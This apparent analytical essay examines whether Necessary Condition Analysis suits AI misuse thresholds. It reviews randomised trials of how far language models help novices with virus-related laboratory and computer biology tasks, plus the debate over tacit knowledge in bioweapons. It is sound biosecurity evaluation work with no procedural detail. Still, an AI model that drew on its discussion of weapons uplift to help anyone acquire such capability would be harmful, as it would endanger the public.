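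NCA examines each condition separately, which can obscure how the conditions interact. *NCA's mathematical backgrounds* includes an example in which the highest possible outcome is the sum of two conditions, X₁ + X₂. Suppose each ranges from 0 to 1. Someone with an X₁ of 0.2 can reach at most 1.2, so the plot of X₁ against the outcome has an empty upper-left corner, and an outcome of 1.5 requires an X₁ of at least 0.5. Yet each condition can replace the other unit for unit. X₁ is necessary only because X₂ cannot go above 1. If X₂ could rise to 1.5, an outcome of 1.5 would not require any X₁.

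An empty corner is therefore consistent with both additive and multiplicative causes. If an attacker's skill and money could replace each other in this way, a skill requirement estimated from poorly funded attackers would not apply to richer ones.

### The permutation test

Dul accepts that nearly every scatter plot may have some empty space in its upper-left corner. Dul, Erwin van der Laan and Roelof Kuik devised a permutation test to check whether chance could explain that space. A computer keeps each case's level of the condition but randomly shuffles the outcomes among the cases, which removes any relationship between the two. It repeats the shuffle, often thousands of times, and calculates d each time. The p value is the proportion of shuffles in which d is at least as large as in the real data.

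Sorjonen and Melin demonstrate the procedure on 12 cases with a d of 0.167. In four of ten shuffles, d was at least that large, so the p value is 0.4 and unrelated variables could easily have produced the empty corner. Researchers usually look for a p value below 0.05, which requires at least four cases. Three cases can be arranged in only six ways, including the real arrangement, so p cannot fall below one in six. Four cases can be arranged in 24 ways, so p can be as low as 0.042.

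Most studies need many more cases. In the simulations in *NCA's statistics*, also from the online guide, about 30 cases were enough to detect a true effect of 0.5 nearly every time. Detecting an effect of 0.1 with 80% probability took about 60 cases when the data were spread evenly below the ceiling, and about 300 when they followed a bell-shaped curve cut off at both ends.

A low p value is evidence that the two variables are related, but it does not show that one is necessary for the other. *NCA's statistics* describes a low p value as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a condition is necessary. Dul and colleagues also require an effect above zero and a theoretical reason to expect necessity. Sorjonen and Melin point out that a significant result already implies an effect above zero, and that people are good at finding reasons for a pattern after they have seen it.

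### Empty corners without necessity

An ordinary correlation can produce an empty corner. If people with more of one quality tend to have more of another, few will be very low on the first and very high on the second, even though nothing prevents that combination. *The Bare Necessities of NCA* (Feraco, 2026) simulated two variables with a correlation of about 0.4. The average effect size d was 0.201 with 250 cases and 0.172 with 10,000. Both are medium effects by Dul's standard, and data this strongly correlated would easily pass the permutation test.

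The decline in d as the sample grew supports Feraco's explanation that larger samples fill in parts of the plot that smaller ones leave empty by chance. But they do so slowly, since 40 times as many cases reduced d by only about a seventh. A researcher who mistook a corner left empty by chance for a sign of necessity would not quickly discover the error by collecting more data.

*NCA's statistics* acknowledges that if variables have no upper or lower limit, as with the normal distribution, the true effect size is zero, and any empty corner in a sample appears only because the sample is finite. Dul replies that many real properties, such as people's height, do have limits. That is true, but a limit on each variable separately does not create a sharp border between them, so researchers still need a theory that explains why low levels of the condition rule out high outcomes.

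Thin data can leave a corner empty even when the variables are unrelated. Suppose 5% of people have a low level of the condition, 2% achieve a high outcome, and neither affects the other. On average, one person in 1,000 would have both, so a sample of 500 would contain no such person about 61% of the time. In 2017, Sorjonen and colleagues showed that unrelated variables can produce large effects when most cases have a high level of the condition and a low outcome. The permutation test guards against this, because the corner is usually just as empty after the values are shuffled.

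Sorjonen and Melin found a different problem with the test. They simulated conditions that were not necessary but were partly sufficient, so that a high level of the condition ruled out the lowest outcomes. The more sufficient they made the condition, the more often the test gave a significant result for necessity. Sufficiency raises many outcomes, and shuffling spreads these high outcomes across the plot, including its upper-left corner. The shuffled plots therefore have smaller empty corners than the real plot, which makes the real one look unusual.

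They call this paradoxical for a method meant to find conditions that are necessary but not sufficient. A defender of the test can answer that a partly sufficient condition is related to the outcome, so the test is right to reject the hypothesis that the two are unrelated. I see no statistical fault in that reply, but it means that a claim of necessity has to rest mostly on theory.

### Outliers, errors and the range of the data

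Because so few cases determine the ceiling, a single case can change the result completely. Suppose one person in the worked example had a condition of 1 and an outcome of 9. The staircase would start at the top of the plot, and d would fall from 0.328 to zero, however many other people were in the sample.

If the case is genuine, this is the correct result. Dul advises researchers to investigate every case near or above the ceiling. An exception may be a measurement error, random variation, a case outside the group that the theory covers, or a case where something substituted for the condition, as the faculty member's word did for the Berkeley applicant. In the 2026 book, Dul allows researchers to correct or remove errors and to keep a claim that is "typically" true despite rare genuine exceptions, but does not specify how rare the exceptions must be. Many exceptions are a reason to reject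 the claim. Setting aside even one exception is risky for catastrophic misuse, because an attacker who found a substitute would be the most important case in the data.

Small samples also tend to make a condition look more necessary than it is. In simulations with a true effect of 0.18, *NCA's statistics* shows that all three ceilings tested overestimated the effect on average when there were few cases. A small sample seldom includes the best possible outcome at each level of the condition, so the estimated ceiling is too low and the estimated requirement is too high. In a study of misuse, this error would exaggerate how much ability an attacker needs and make a weak model look safer than it is. Measurement error usually has the opposite effect, because it pushes some cases above the true ceiling.

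Feraco's main complaint is that d depends on how researchers measure the variables. His simulations kept the underlying relationship the same but changed the scoring. Going from four answer options to seven on a questionnaire raised the average d from 0.080 to 0.165, which crosses Dul's cut-off, although the correlation hardly changed. Using more reliable questions raised the correlation from 0.255 to 0.366 but lowered d from 0.132 to 0.087.

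NCA has no model of measurement error. Dul holds that researchers can use any data as long as the scores are meaningful, valid and reliable. Feraco thinks psychological scores rarely meet that standard, but accepts that the method can make sense for quantities with natural units, such as the minimum salary a bank requires for a loan. Benchmark scores for AI models are more like questionnaire scores than salaries, because they depend on which questions evaluators choose and how well evaluators elicit the model's ability.

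The range of the sample also affects d. If researchers in the worked example had studied only people with a condition of 3 or more, the empty area would be 10 units out of 48, and d would be 0.21 instead of 0.328. The requirements would not change. For example, an outcome of 7 would still require a condition of 5. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using theoretical limits for the scope, if they know those limits.

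### The dispute with QCA

In 2018 the methodologist Thiem published a critique of NCA. According to Sorjonen and Melin, Thiem's position is that Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA), the set-based method with the consistency score, is superior. Dul, Barbara Vis and Gary Goertz replied, in the title of their article, that NCA "does exactly what it should do when applied properly". Dul (2020) describes the two methods as complementary in *Comparing NCA and QCA*.

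QCA and NCA differ most clearly in the line they use. QCA compares every case with a fixed diagonal, where the condition and outcome scores are equal, while NCA researchers fit the line to the data. If both scales in the worked example ran from 0 to 1, a person at the bottom of the condition scale could have an outcome of 0.25. That person's point would lie above the diagonal and lower the QCA consistency score. An NCA ceiling would pass over the same point, and the researcher would conclude that the condition is unnecessary for low outcomes but necessary for higher ones.

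NCA gives a more useful answer here if the ceiling is real. But a fixed line is easier to prove wrong, because researchers cannot move it to fit their cases. Dul reports that QCA normally identifies considerably fewer necessary conditions than NCA. Whether that counts for or against NCA depends on how many of the extra conditions are genuine, which researchers cannot tell from the data alone.

The choice between QCA and NCA can affect practical advice. Young and Poon used QCA to study why information technology projects succeed, and concluded that support from top managers was much more important than the factors companies usually emphasise. When Dul applied NCA to their data, high-level planning had the largest effect size (0.33), followed by top management support (0.30). The highest level of success required four of the five factors in the data.

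### Storks and births

Dul gives a good example of how NCA can mislead. In the Oldenburg region of Germany, over about a decade, years with many births were also years with many nesting storks. The upper-left corner of the plot is empty, and the effect size d is 0.73, which is very large. Taken literally, the result means that a high number of births requires a high number of storks.

A more likely explanation is that population growth increased both births and storks. More people had more babies and built more houses with chimneys, where storks like to nest. A ceiling line cannot distinguish this explanation from the one that births require storks, because both would leave the same corner of the plot empty. Dul's book calls this causal underdetermination and concludes that researchers need a theory of why the outcome cannot occur without the condition and why nothing else can compensate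 for its absence.

An experiment would provide stronger evidence. Dul suggests removing the condition from a randomly chosen group and checking whether the outcome disappears there but not in a control group. If births continued at the same rate after the storks were removed, storks would not be necessary for births.

Dul acknowledges that many published claims of necessity rest on unconvincing evidence. *SCoRe checklist* (Dul, 2026), a quality checklist for NCA studies, sets a minimum score of 60 out of 100 for publication. Free software makes the method's calculations easier, but researchers still have to supply the theory. Dul and the package's maintainer, Govert Buijs, are still developing the software and had reached version 5.1.0 by November 2026.

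### The missing outcome data

The data that NCA requires is almost entirely missing for catastrophic misuse. Successful cases would be the most informative, as they are for revolutions, but there are almost none to collect.

The sample sizes given earlier understate the difficulty, because a study of 300 attacks with no catastrophe could not show what a catastrophe requires. Suppose half of all attackers have an ability that makes no difference to their success. Four successful attackers would all have it about 6% of the time, and five about 3% of the time, so at least five catastrophes would be needed to get below the usual 5% significance level. If nine in ten attackers had the ability, 29 would be needed. A single catastrophe would be enough only if fewer than one attacker in 20 had the ability, and even then it would show only that the ability and the outcome were related.

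With no catastrophes in the data, the top of the plot is empty at every level of the condition. Suppose a harm scale runs from 1 to 9 and no attack has ever exceeded 3. If researchers used the full scale as the scope, at least 48 of the 64 units would be empty, and d would be at least 0.75. This very large effect would not be due to the condition, because even the most capable attackers would have caused no more than a 3. Shuffling the cases would leave the same band empty, so the band would not affect the permutation test's p-value.

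Researchers could instead end the scope at the worst attack so far, but then they could draw conclusions only about lesser harms. In Dul's formulas, the inverse of the ceiling is undefined for any outcome above the highest peer. The level of ability that a catastrophe requires is one of these undefined values, so NCA cannot estimate it from data that contain no catastrophe. Extending the ceiling line upwards would mean guessing about attacks that nobody has observed.

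It is also unclear what should count as a case. In the sales data, ambition and sales ability belong to the same person. In misuse, a company measures a model's ability, but the harm comes from an attacker who may also use other models, books or colleagues. If researchers recorded only the model's ability, an attacker who got help elsewhere would appear to have succeeded without that ability. Recording everything the attacker could draw on might show what an attack requires, but not whether a particular model had to supply it.

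Proxy tasks provide many more successes than real attacks do, and randomised trials record how people perform on them with and without a model. A ceiling drawn from these results would describe what the proxy task requires. To apply it to a real attack, researchers would need to show that the attack requires at least as much.

Dul's book lists introductions to NCA for fields including human resources, tourism, public health and education, but not for AI evaluation. The AI companies base their thresholds on threat modelling and expert consultation. These methods rely heavily on judgement, but unlike a ceiling line, they can address attacks that have not yet happened.

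## What randomised uplift trials found

Capability tests measure what a model can do by itself, but misuse depends on what a person can do with its help. The most rigorous uplift studies are randomised trials, which randomly assign participants to either the model or a specified alternative. This should make the groups similar in talent, motivation and experience, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, access to the model is the likely reason.

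Each participant has two possible outcomes, Y₁ with the model and Y₀ without it, but researchers only ever see one of them. They therefore compare averages:

average effect = average Y₁ − average Y₀

If the outcome is success or failure, each average is a success rate, and researchers often report the risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second. Either figure measures the effect of having access, whether or not participants use it well.

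### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial up to that time of AI help with physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of experience with the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

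All 153 participants received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers randomly split them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff taught them safety but no biology. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Those judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

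Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that interval implies a rate of about 1.6% to 17% with models. The trial found no sign that models helped people finish, but it could not rule out that they more than doubled the success rate.

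The interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

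There were some signs of a benefit on individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. This comparison is less reliable because access to the model could have affected who kept attending. The model group also finished cell culture about six days sooner.

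Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By this estimate, language models have about an 85% probability of helping at least a little, and a large effect is unlikely. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome they registered in advance.

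The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. More people in the model group completed every step except the final step of molecular cloning. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so an early lead carries over to later steps. They are still reasonable evidence that models helped novices get started and go further, even though the models did not help them finish.

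### Eight sets of tasks on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Researchers at the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and elsewhere gave novices questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several language models as well as the internet, while controls had only the internet.

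Novices with models had an accuracy of just over 17%, compared with about 5% for controls. This is a large effect, about a 3.4-fold increase. The paper's headline result says they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Reading it as a ratio of accuracies overstates the effect.

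The average scores on four of the tests show how much the benefit varied:

| Test | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, fragment task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Four of the benchmarks had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with models beat the experts on three. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, for instance, the experts scored 31%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, so the results don't show that a novice with a chatbot knows more than a working virologist.

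Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices 25.3%. The participants must have rejected, misunderstood or failed to ask for many correct answers. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Assisted novices scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants found questions from that test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

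The study was only partly a randomised trial. Of its 57 participants, 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned these 47 to a condition, and each typically did one long task. The other ten, who had studied subjects such as English and philosophy, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with models and without them. Comparing each person's results with and without models removes the effect of differences in ability between people, but results from ten people may not apply to novices in general.

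### Why the two results differ

Both studies used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the difference. Chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. At the lower end of the computer study's interval, models would have raised accuracy from 5% to about 12%, a factor of 2.4, which is just inside the range consistent with the laboratory trial's results.

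A more convincing explanation is that participants had to do different things in the two studies. A novice who does not understand a multiple-choice question can copy the model's answer and still be right. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the model's instructions by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

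A trial's result also depends on how it defines success. The computer study counted each answer separately, while the laboratory trial's main outcome required people to complete three difficult tasks. A model that helped greatly with two of them would not change that outcome if participants still failed the third.

The third task may also have exposed a weakness in the models. Hong and colleagues found that participants got good step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled with molecular cloning, where the models often made mistakes. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and also found frequent incorrect advice.

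Some participants in the laboratory used the models poorly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so encouraging more use might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

### Earlier and later trials

Two studies published in 2024 compared written plans for biological attacks. The research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 small teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from 2023. Experts rated the plans for feasibility, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to half of 100 participants (50 experts and 50 students) and found at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.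 Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) describes a much larger trial of written plans, run by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights with 527 non-experts. One group used the internet to plan an attack, another used an unreleased model, and a third used the internet first, then revised its plans with the model on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers confirmed material uplift for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

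To count as material uplift, a difference had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. This standard reduces false alarms, but a model that helped greatly with new plans and hardly at all with revisions would not meet it, even though an attacker needs help with only one of them.

The revision comparison also cannot separate the model's help from the benefit of a second day's work, because everyone who revised a plan had the model. This would tend to overstate the model's help, which is at least an error on the side of caution.

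Other recent trials have come from companies preparing to release a model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 20 novices who had no education in science or technology. Ten used Beam, an open-weight model that Reflection AI was about to publish, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for making a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi group, but one person produced about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

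The company concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial does not support this, because it had no internet-only group, so it could not measure what either model added. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that Beam is no more helpful than a model people can already download, although 20 participants are too few to establish even that. Using an existing model as the baseline also means that a series of small improvements could pass unnoticed, a drawback shared by Meta's definition of an uplift study.

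In early 2025, Anthropic's internal trials, with about ten people in each condition, found that Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores on a biological planning task by 2.53. More recent exercises have involved specialists. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Participants worked on two difficult scientific scenarios, and 13 of 16 in one and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.

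### Successes without a model

Dul suggests testing necessity by removing the condition from a randomly chosen group and checking whether the outcome disappears. An uplift trial comes close to this experiment. In the Active Site trial, five people in the internet-only group completed the core workflow, and more than half of the group succeeded at cell culture. Access to a language model was therefore not necessary for these tasks.

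Some of those five may have used AI secretly, since four people in the internet group said in an exit survey that they had occasionally used AI tools to help them study. But even if all four were among the five who finished, the fifth reported no such use, and one person finishing without AI is enough to show that AI wasn't necessary.

These successes count against the claim that a model must supply what a novice needs. Participants presumably acquired the relevant knowledge and skill from websites, videos and practice, so the results are consistent with the claim that somebody must have both. The results also don't show that a novice could carry out an attack without AI, because the trial provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks that participants never had to combine into one project.

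Even if nobody in the internet group had succeeded, the trial would not have shown that the AI capability was necessary. With no successes among 76 people, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. Someone who had nearly finished after eight weeks might also have succeeded after ten.

### What a null average leaves open

Suppose a share h of people would succeed only with the model, and a share d would succeed only without it, perhaps because the model would mislead them. People who would succeed either way, or fail either way, make no difference to the average, so

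average effect = h − d

In the Active Site trial, the success rate was about 1.4 percentage points lower with a model than without one. If we take the success rates at face value, h (the share of people who would succeed only with a model) could be zero and d (the share who would succeed only without one) could be 1.4%. But h could also be 5.2% and d 6.6%, in which case all four people who finished with a model would have failed without one. The probability of necessity for those four successes could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%.

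The second possibility is extreme, but some people could well do worse with a model. Participants received wrong advice, and some may have wasted days on it. If a model causes one novice to succeed and another to fail, its average effect is zero, but if both were attackers, the one who succeeded could still cause a catastrophe.

A trial can also miss a small minority who benefit greatly. If one novice in 100 could succeed only with the model, a group of 77 would contain no such person about 46% of the time. The Kimi K3 results may be an example. The typical participant scored zero, but one scored 56. That person may have been unusually good at using the model, or unusually capable even without it, and without an internet-only group there is no way to tell which.

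A null average also does not show that the model lacks a capability. In the Amazon trial, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better for 19% of biological plans and 69% of chemical ones, although the researchers confirmed no material uplift in either field. The models in the computer study could correctly answer many questions that the novices using them got wrong. An attacker who was better at eliciting those answers would gain more than the average participant did.

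Luca Righetti, who helped to lead the Active Site trial, writes for METR (2026) that a trial may underestimate what other people could do with the same model, because the result depends on both the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it. Users may improve with practice, and other companies may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Righetti still considers the Active Site trial very informative, because it surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk.

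Null results from uplift trials are useful evidence about whether a model makes a material contribution to misuse, the standard most companies now use. The average effect directly estimates the model's contribution, at least for people like the participants. The Active Site estimate makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled novices' success rate on a typical laboratory task, but it doesn't rule out a doubling, which some people would call substantial.

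### Large effects without necessity

The computer study suggests that models were necessary for most of the correct answers that novices gave with them. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and 17% with models. If the groups were otherwise comparable, at most 5 of those 17 percentage points came from answers that would have been right without a model, so at least about 70% of the model group's correct answers would have been wrong without one.

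The controls still got about one in 20 right, so models were not necessary for correct answers in general. Most participants with access to models could switch between several, and if one had been unavailable, another might have given the same answer. The result therefore does not show that any particular model was necessary.

On Long-Form Virology, the exception among the eight benchmarks, people without models did at least as well as people with them. The researchers had given all participants the main scientific paper they needed, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants could therefore read the information instead of searching for it. If so, that one paper replaced much of the help a model would have provided. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and the models refused some requests.

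Deadlines can make a model look necessary when it only saves time. Most participants in the Mythos 5.2 exercise thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, but they did not try the task without it. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, or roughly 120 hours. An attacker who can wait three weeks does not strictly need the model. The time saved can still matter a great deal, because an attacker might give up, run out of money or attract attention during those weeks.

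Trials are also limited as evidence for a capability threshold because participants receive a whole model, with its factual knowledge, its ability to plan and its skill at finding mistakes. If they do better, the average effect does not show which of these made the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that responses written with models more often corrected major errors, and suggest that this may account for more of the benefit than explanations or research did. But they did not test a model that lacked only the ability to correct errors.

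A trial could test whether a capability is necessary by giving different groups versions of a model that differ only in that capability. If people succeeded without it, the capability would not be necessary. Such versions would be difficult to make because capabilities overlap, but comparing several existing models could provide some clues. Righetti notes that adding another model is fairly straightforward once researchers have recruited participants.

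### Participants, attackers and newer models

The participants in these trials differed from real attackers in ways that could make the results too reassuring or too alarming. Active Site paid people by the hour and prohibited them from studying the tasks outside sessions or asking anyone for help. An attacker could work every evening, hire a tutor and keep going for a year. But Active Site's participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or hide what they were doing, so the trial did not measure whether a model would help or hinder those parts of an attack.

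Real attackers would differ from a random sample of novices, since a few might be exceptionally patient and some would have training. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more than a limited education in the relevant field, reasoning that experts can already plan such attacks and so a model would not newly enable them. This suits a threshold about novices, but it leaves out trained people who could have succeeded eventually and would succeed sooner with a model's help. Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

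Models also change faster than researchers can test them. According to Righetti, four frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, and participants received two of these only in the final weeks. The paper appeared in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

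By the time a trial is published, the models in it may be well behind the best available. Reflection AI tested Beam and 12 other open models on a July 2026 version of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The weakest scored 48.3% on its own, compared with 41.3% for novices using the leading models of 2025. The novices may have taken a different version of the test, and a higher score doesn't guarantee that a novice would do better in a laboratory. Even so, a null result from a 2025 trial is weak evidence about a model released at the end of 2026.

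In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 said that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The models in the Active Site trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released 16 months earlier. The trial's average effect therefore does not show how much a novice would gain from the newer model.

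Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for each release in between. If a trial later found more uplift than expected, the company could strengthen its safeguards. The delay in detecting the extra uplift may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely and the company controls access to the model. Righetti acknowledges that this approach fails for releases a company cannot reverse.

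## Whether hands-on skill is a necessary condition

Researchers disagree about why language models did not help more novices finish the Active Site trial. Rodriguez and colleagues report that some people took the result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. A better chatbot will not overcome the problem if attackers need tacit knowledge and a chatbot can offer only words, but the next release might if the earlier models were just too weak.

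*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea of tacit knowledge to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 about local understanding that buyers and sellers cannot fully put into words, and to Michael Polanyi, who argued in 1966 that science relies on know-how from traditions and learned practice.

Hardly anyone disputes that laboratory work takes skill. But an attacker who lacks that skill may be able to learn it, so a company should be reassured about its chatbot only if attackers can't pick up the skill from written advice, videos and practice. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* sensibly states the reassuring argument as a conditional: if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel, judgement and years of practice, AI can contribute less, "at least for now".

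### Evidence from weapons programmes

In Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, says that her oral history of the American and Soviet programmes led her to think the main barrier to making biological weapons was knowledge. She says analysts went wrong by judging these weapons as they judge nuclear ones. They looked for a bottleneck in materials and technology, and concluded that the weapons were easy to make because much of the technology has civilian uses and is on sale. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's account of her 2014 book, also describes the book's key argument as being that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle. Tacit knowledge could be the main obstacle without being a necessary condition, because some people may find a way around the need for it.

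In a later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies the argument to AI and makes a stronger claim. Her main examples are two Soviet weapons, based on anthrax and smallpox, that a Russian institute designed for other facilities to produce. The facilities received extensive instructions and samples but could not produce the weapons until the designers came to help. Producing the anthrax weapon at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, took five years. After a visiting team filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, adapting the instructions to the site took three more years of experiments and testing.

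The Stepnogorsk case is better evidence than a list of failures, because the same facility failed with written instructions alone and succeeded after the visit. But even extensive instructions can leave out a lot, so the visitors may have told the staff things that somebody could have written down. The case doesn't show whether the staff lacked knowledge of that kind, which a chatbot might supply, or knowledge that nobody could put into words. It also doesn't show that the staff would never have succeeded without the visit, since they evidently learned a lot by experiment.

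Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that tacit knowledge is held by individuals, by teams that have worked together, and in an organisation's culture. She writes that "all are necessary" to repeat past work or adapt it, and that no single person can have them all. Taken literally, this means nobody working alone could repeat such work. But she also says that losing one of these stores makes repeating the work "very difficult or impossible", and a task can be very difficult without a skill even if the skill isn't necessary. She accepts that a group could build up the knowledge over time, although secrecy tends to slow its learning. On that account, time can partly make up for missing skill, as in the additive picture of causes.

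She also objects that most assessments of AI cover only the first stage of making a weapon. A biological agent still has to be turned into a weapon, and each later stage demands different skills. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats success in a laboratory trial as success in an attack. But the American and Soviet governments wanted weapons for military use, and an attacker planning something smaller or cruder may not need everything they did.

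Kathleen Vogel's book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* uses some of the same history to explain how social factors have shaped American assessments of the bioweapons threat. Its cases, according to Georgia Tech's notice for a talk on the book, are Soviet anthrax weapons, the supposed Iraqi mobile weapons laboratories and two experiments in synthetic genomics. According to Patel's 2013 write-up of the talk, Vogel argued that analysts concentrate on written knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge that the work requires. That could explain why some assessments are too alarming, but it does not establish how much tacit knowledge an attacker needs or whether an attacker could acquire it along the way. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also both rely on the Soviet anthrax programme, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their cases were independent.

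Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI would not remove the barrier, because novices cannot tell when its advice is wrong and because even perfect advice would not give them the skill to carry it out. Better models weaken the first reason, since they make fewer mistakes for a novice to miss, but not the second.

### A counterexample from chemistry

By contrast, a June 2025 version of Brent and McKelvey's RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, states that safety assessments "mistakenly assume" that developing biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. The paper's main counterexample is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no real scientific training and taught himself complex chemical work, largely from the internet.

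A counterexample is the right kind of evidence against a claim of necessity, but Breivik lacked a scientific education, which is different from practical skill. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* describes his notes as showing that he had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly deal with unexpected problems, which is how people usually acquire tacit knowledge. His case counts against the claim that an attacker must start with the skill or learn it from a teacher, but it leaves open whether an attacker must have the skill by the end. The refuted claim matters more to a company because, if true, it would have meant that novices were kept out.

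The other difficulty is that Breivik made explosives, not a pathogen. To connect the two, Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. That may be true, but a complex procedure can tolerate mistakes that would ruin a simpler one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that biological agents are sensitive to handling and to their surroundings, which a comparison of complexity could easily leave out. The chemical case makes it less plausible that biology requires a teacher, but only a biological case could refute the claim.

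Brent and McKelvey's second argument is that tacit knowledge can be divided into smaller abilities, many of which a model can explain in words. In conversations with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), they found that all three gave accurate guidance for a virology task they use as a test case. This is good evidence that more of the work can be put into words than many people assumed, but someone can be given an accurate description of a task and still be unable to do it.

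Part of this disagreement is about definitions. The RAND paper treats tacit knowledge as knowledge that people cannot easily articulate, so whatever a model explains stops being tacit. Such explanations shrink the category, but they don't show that a novice can do without the knowledge that is still tacit. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that analysts avoid the problem by reducing tacit knowledge to tips that better tools could turn into text.

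Brent and McKelvey also conducted the conversations themselves. Hong and colleagues, who ran the Active Site trial, suggest that experts can ask targeted questions and recognise poor answers, while novices may not know what to ask next. Participants in the trial used newer models and still received a lot of wrong advice about molecular cloning. A model's accurate answers to researchers are therefore weak evidence that it would answer a beginner accurately.

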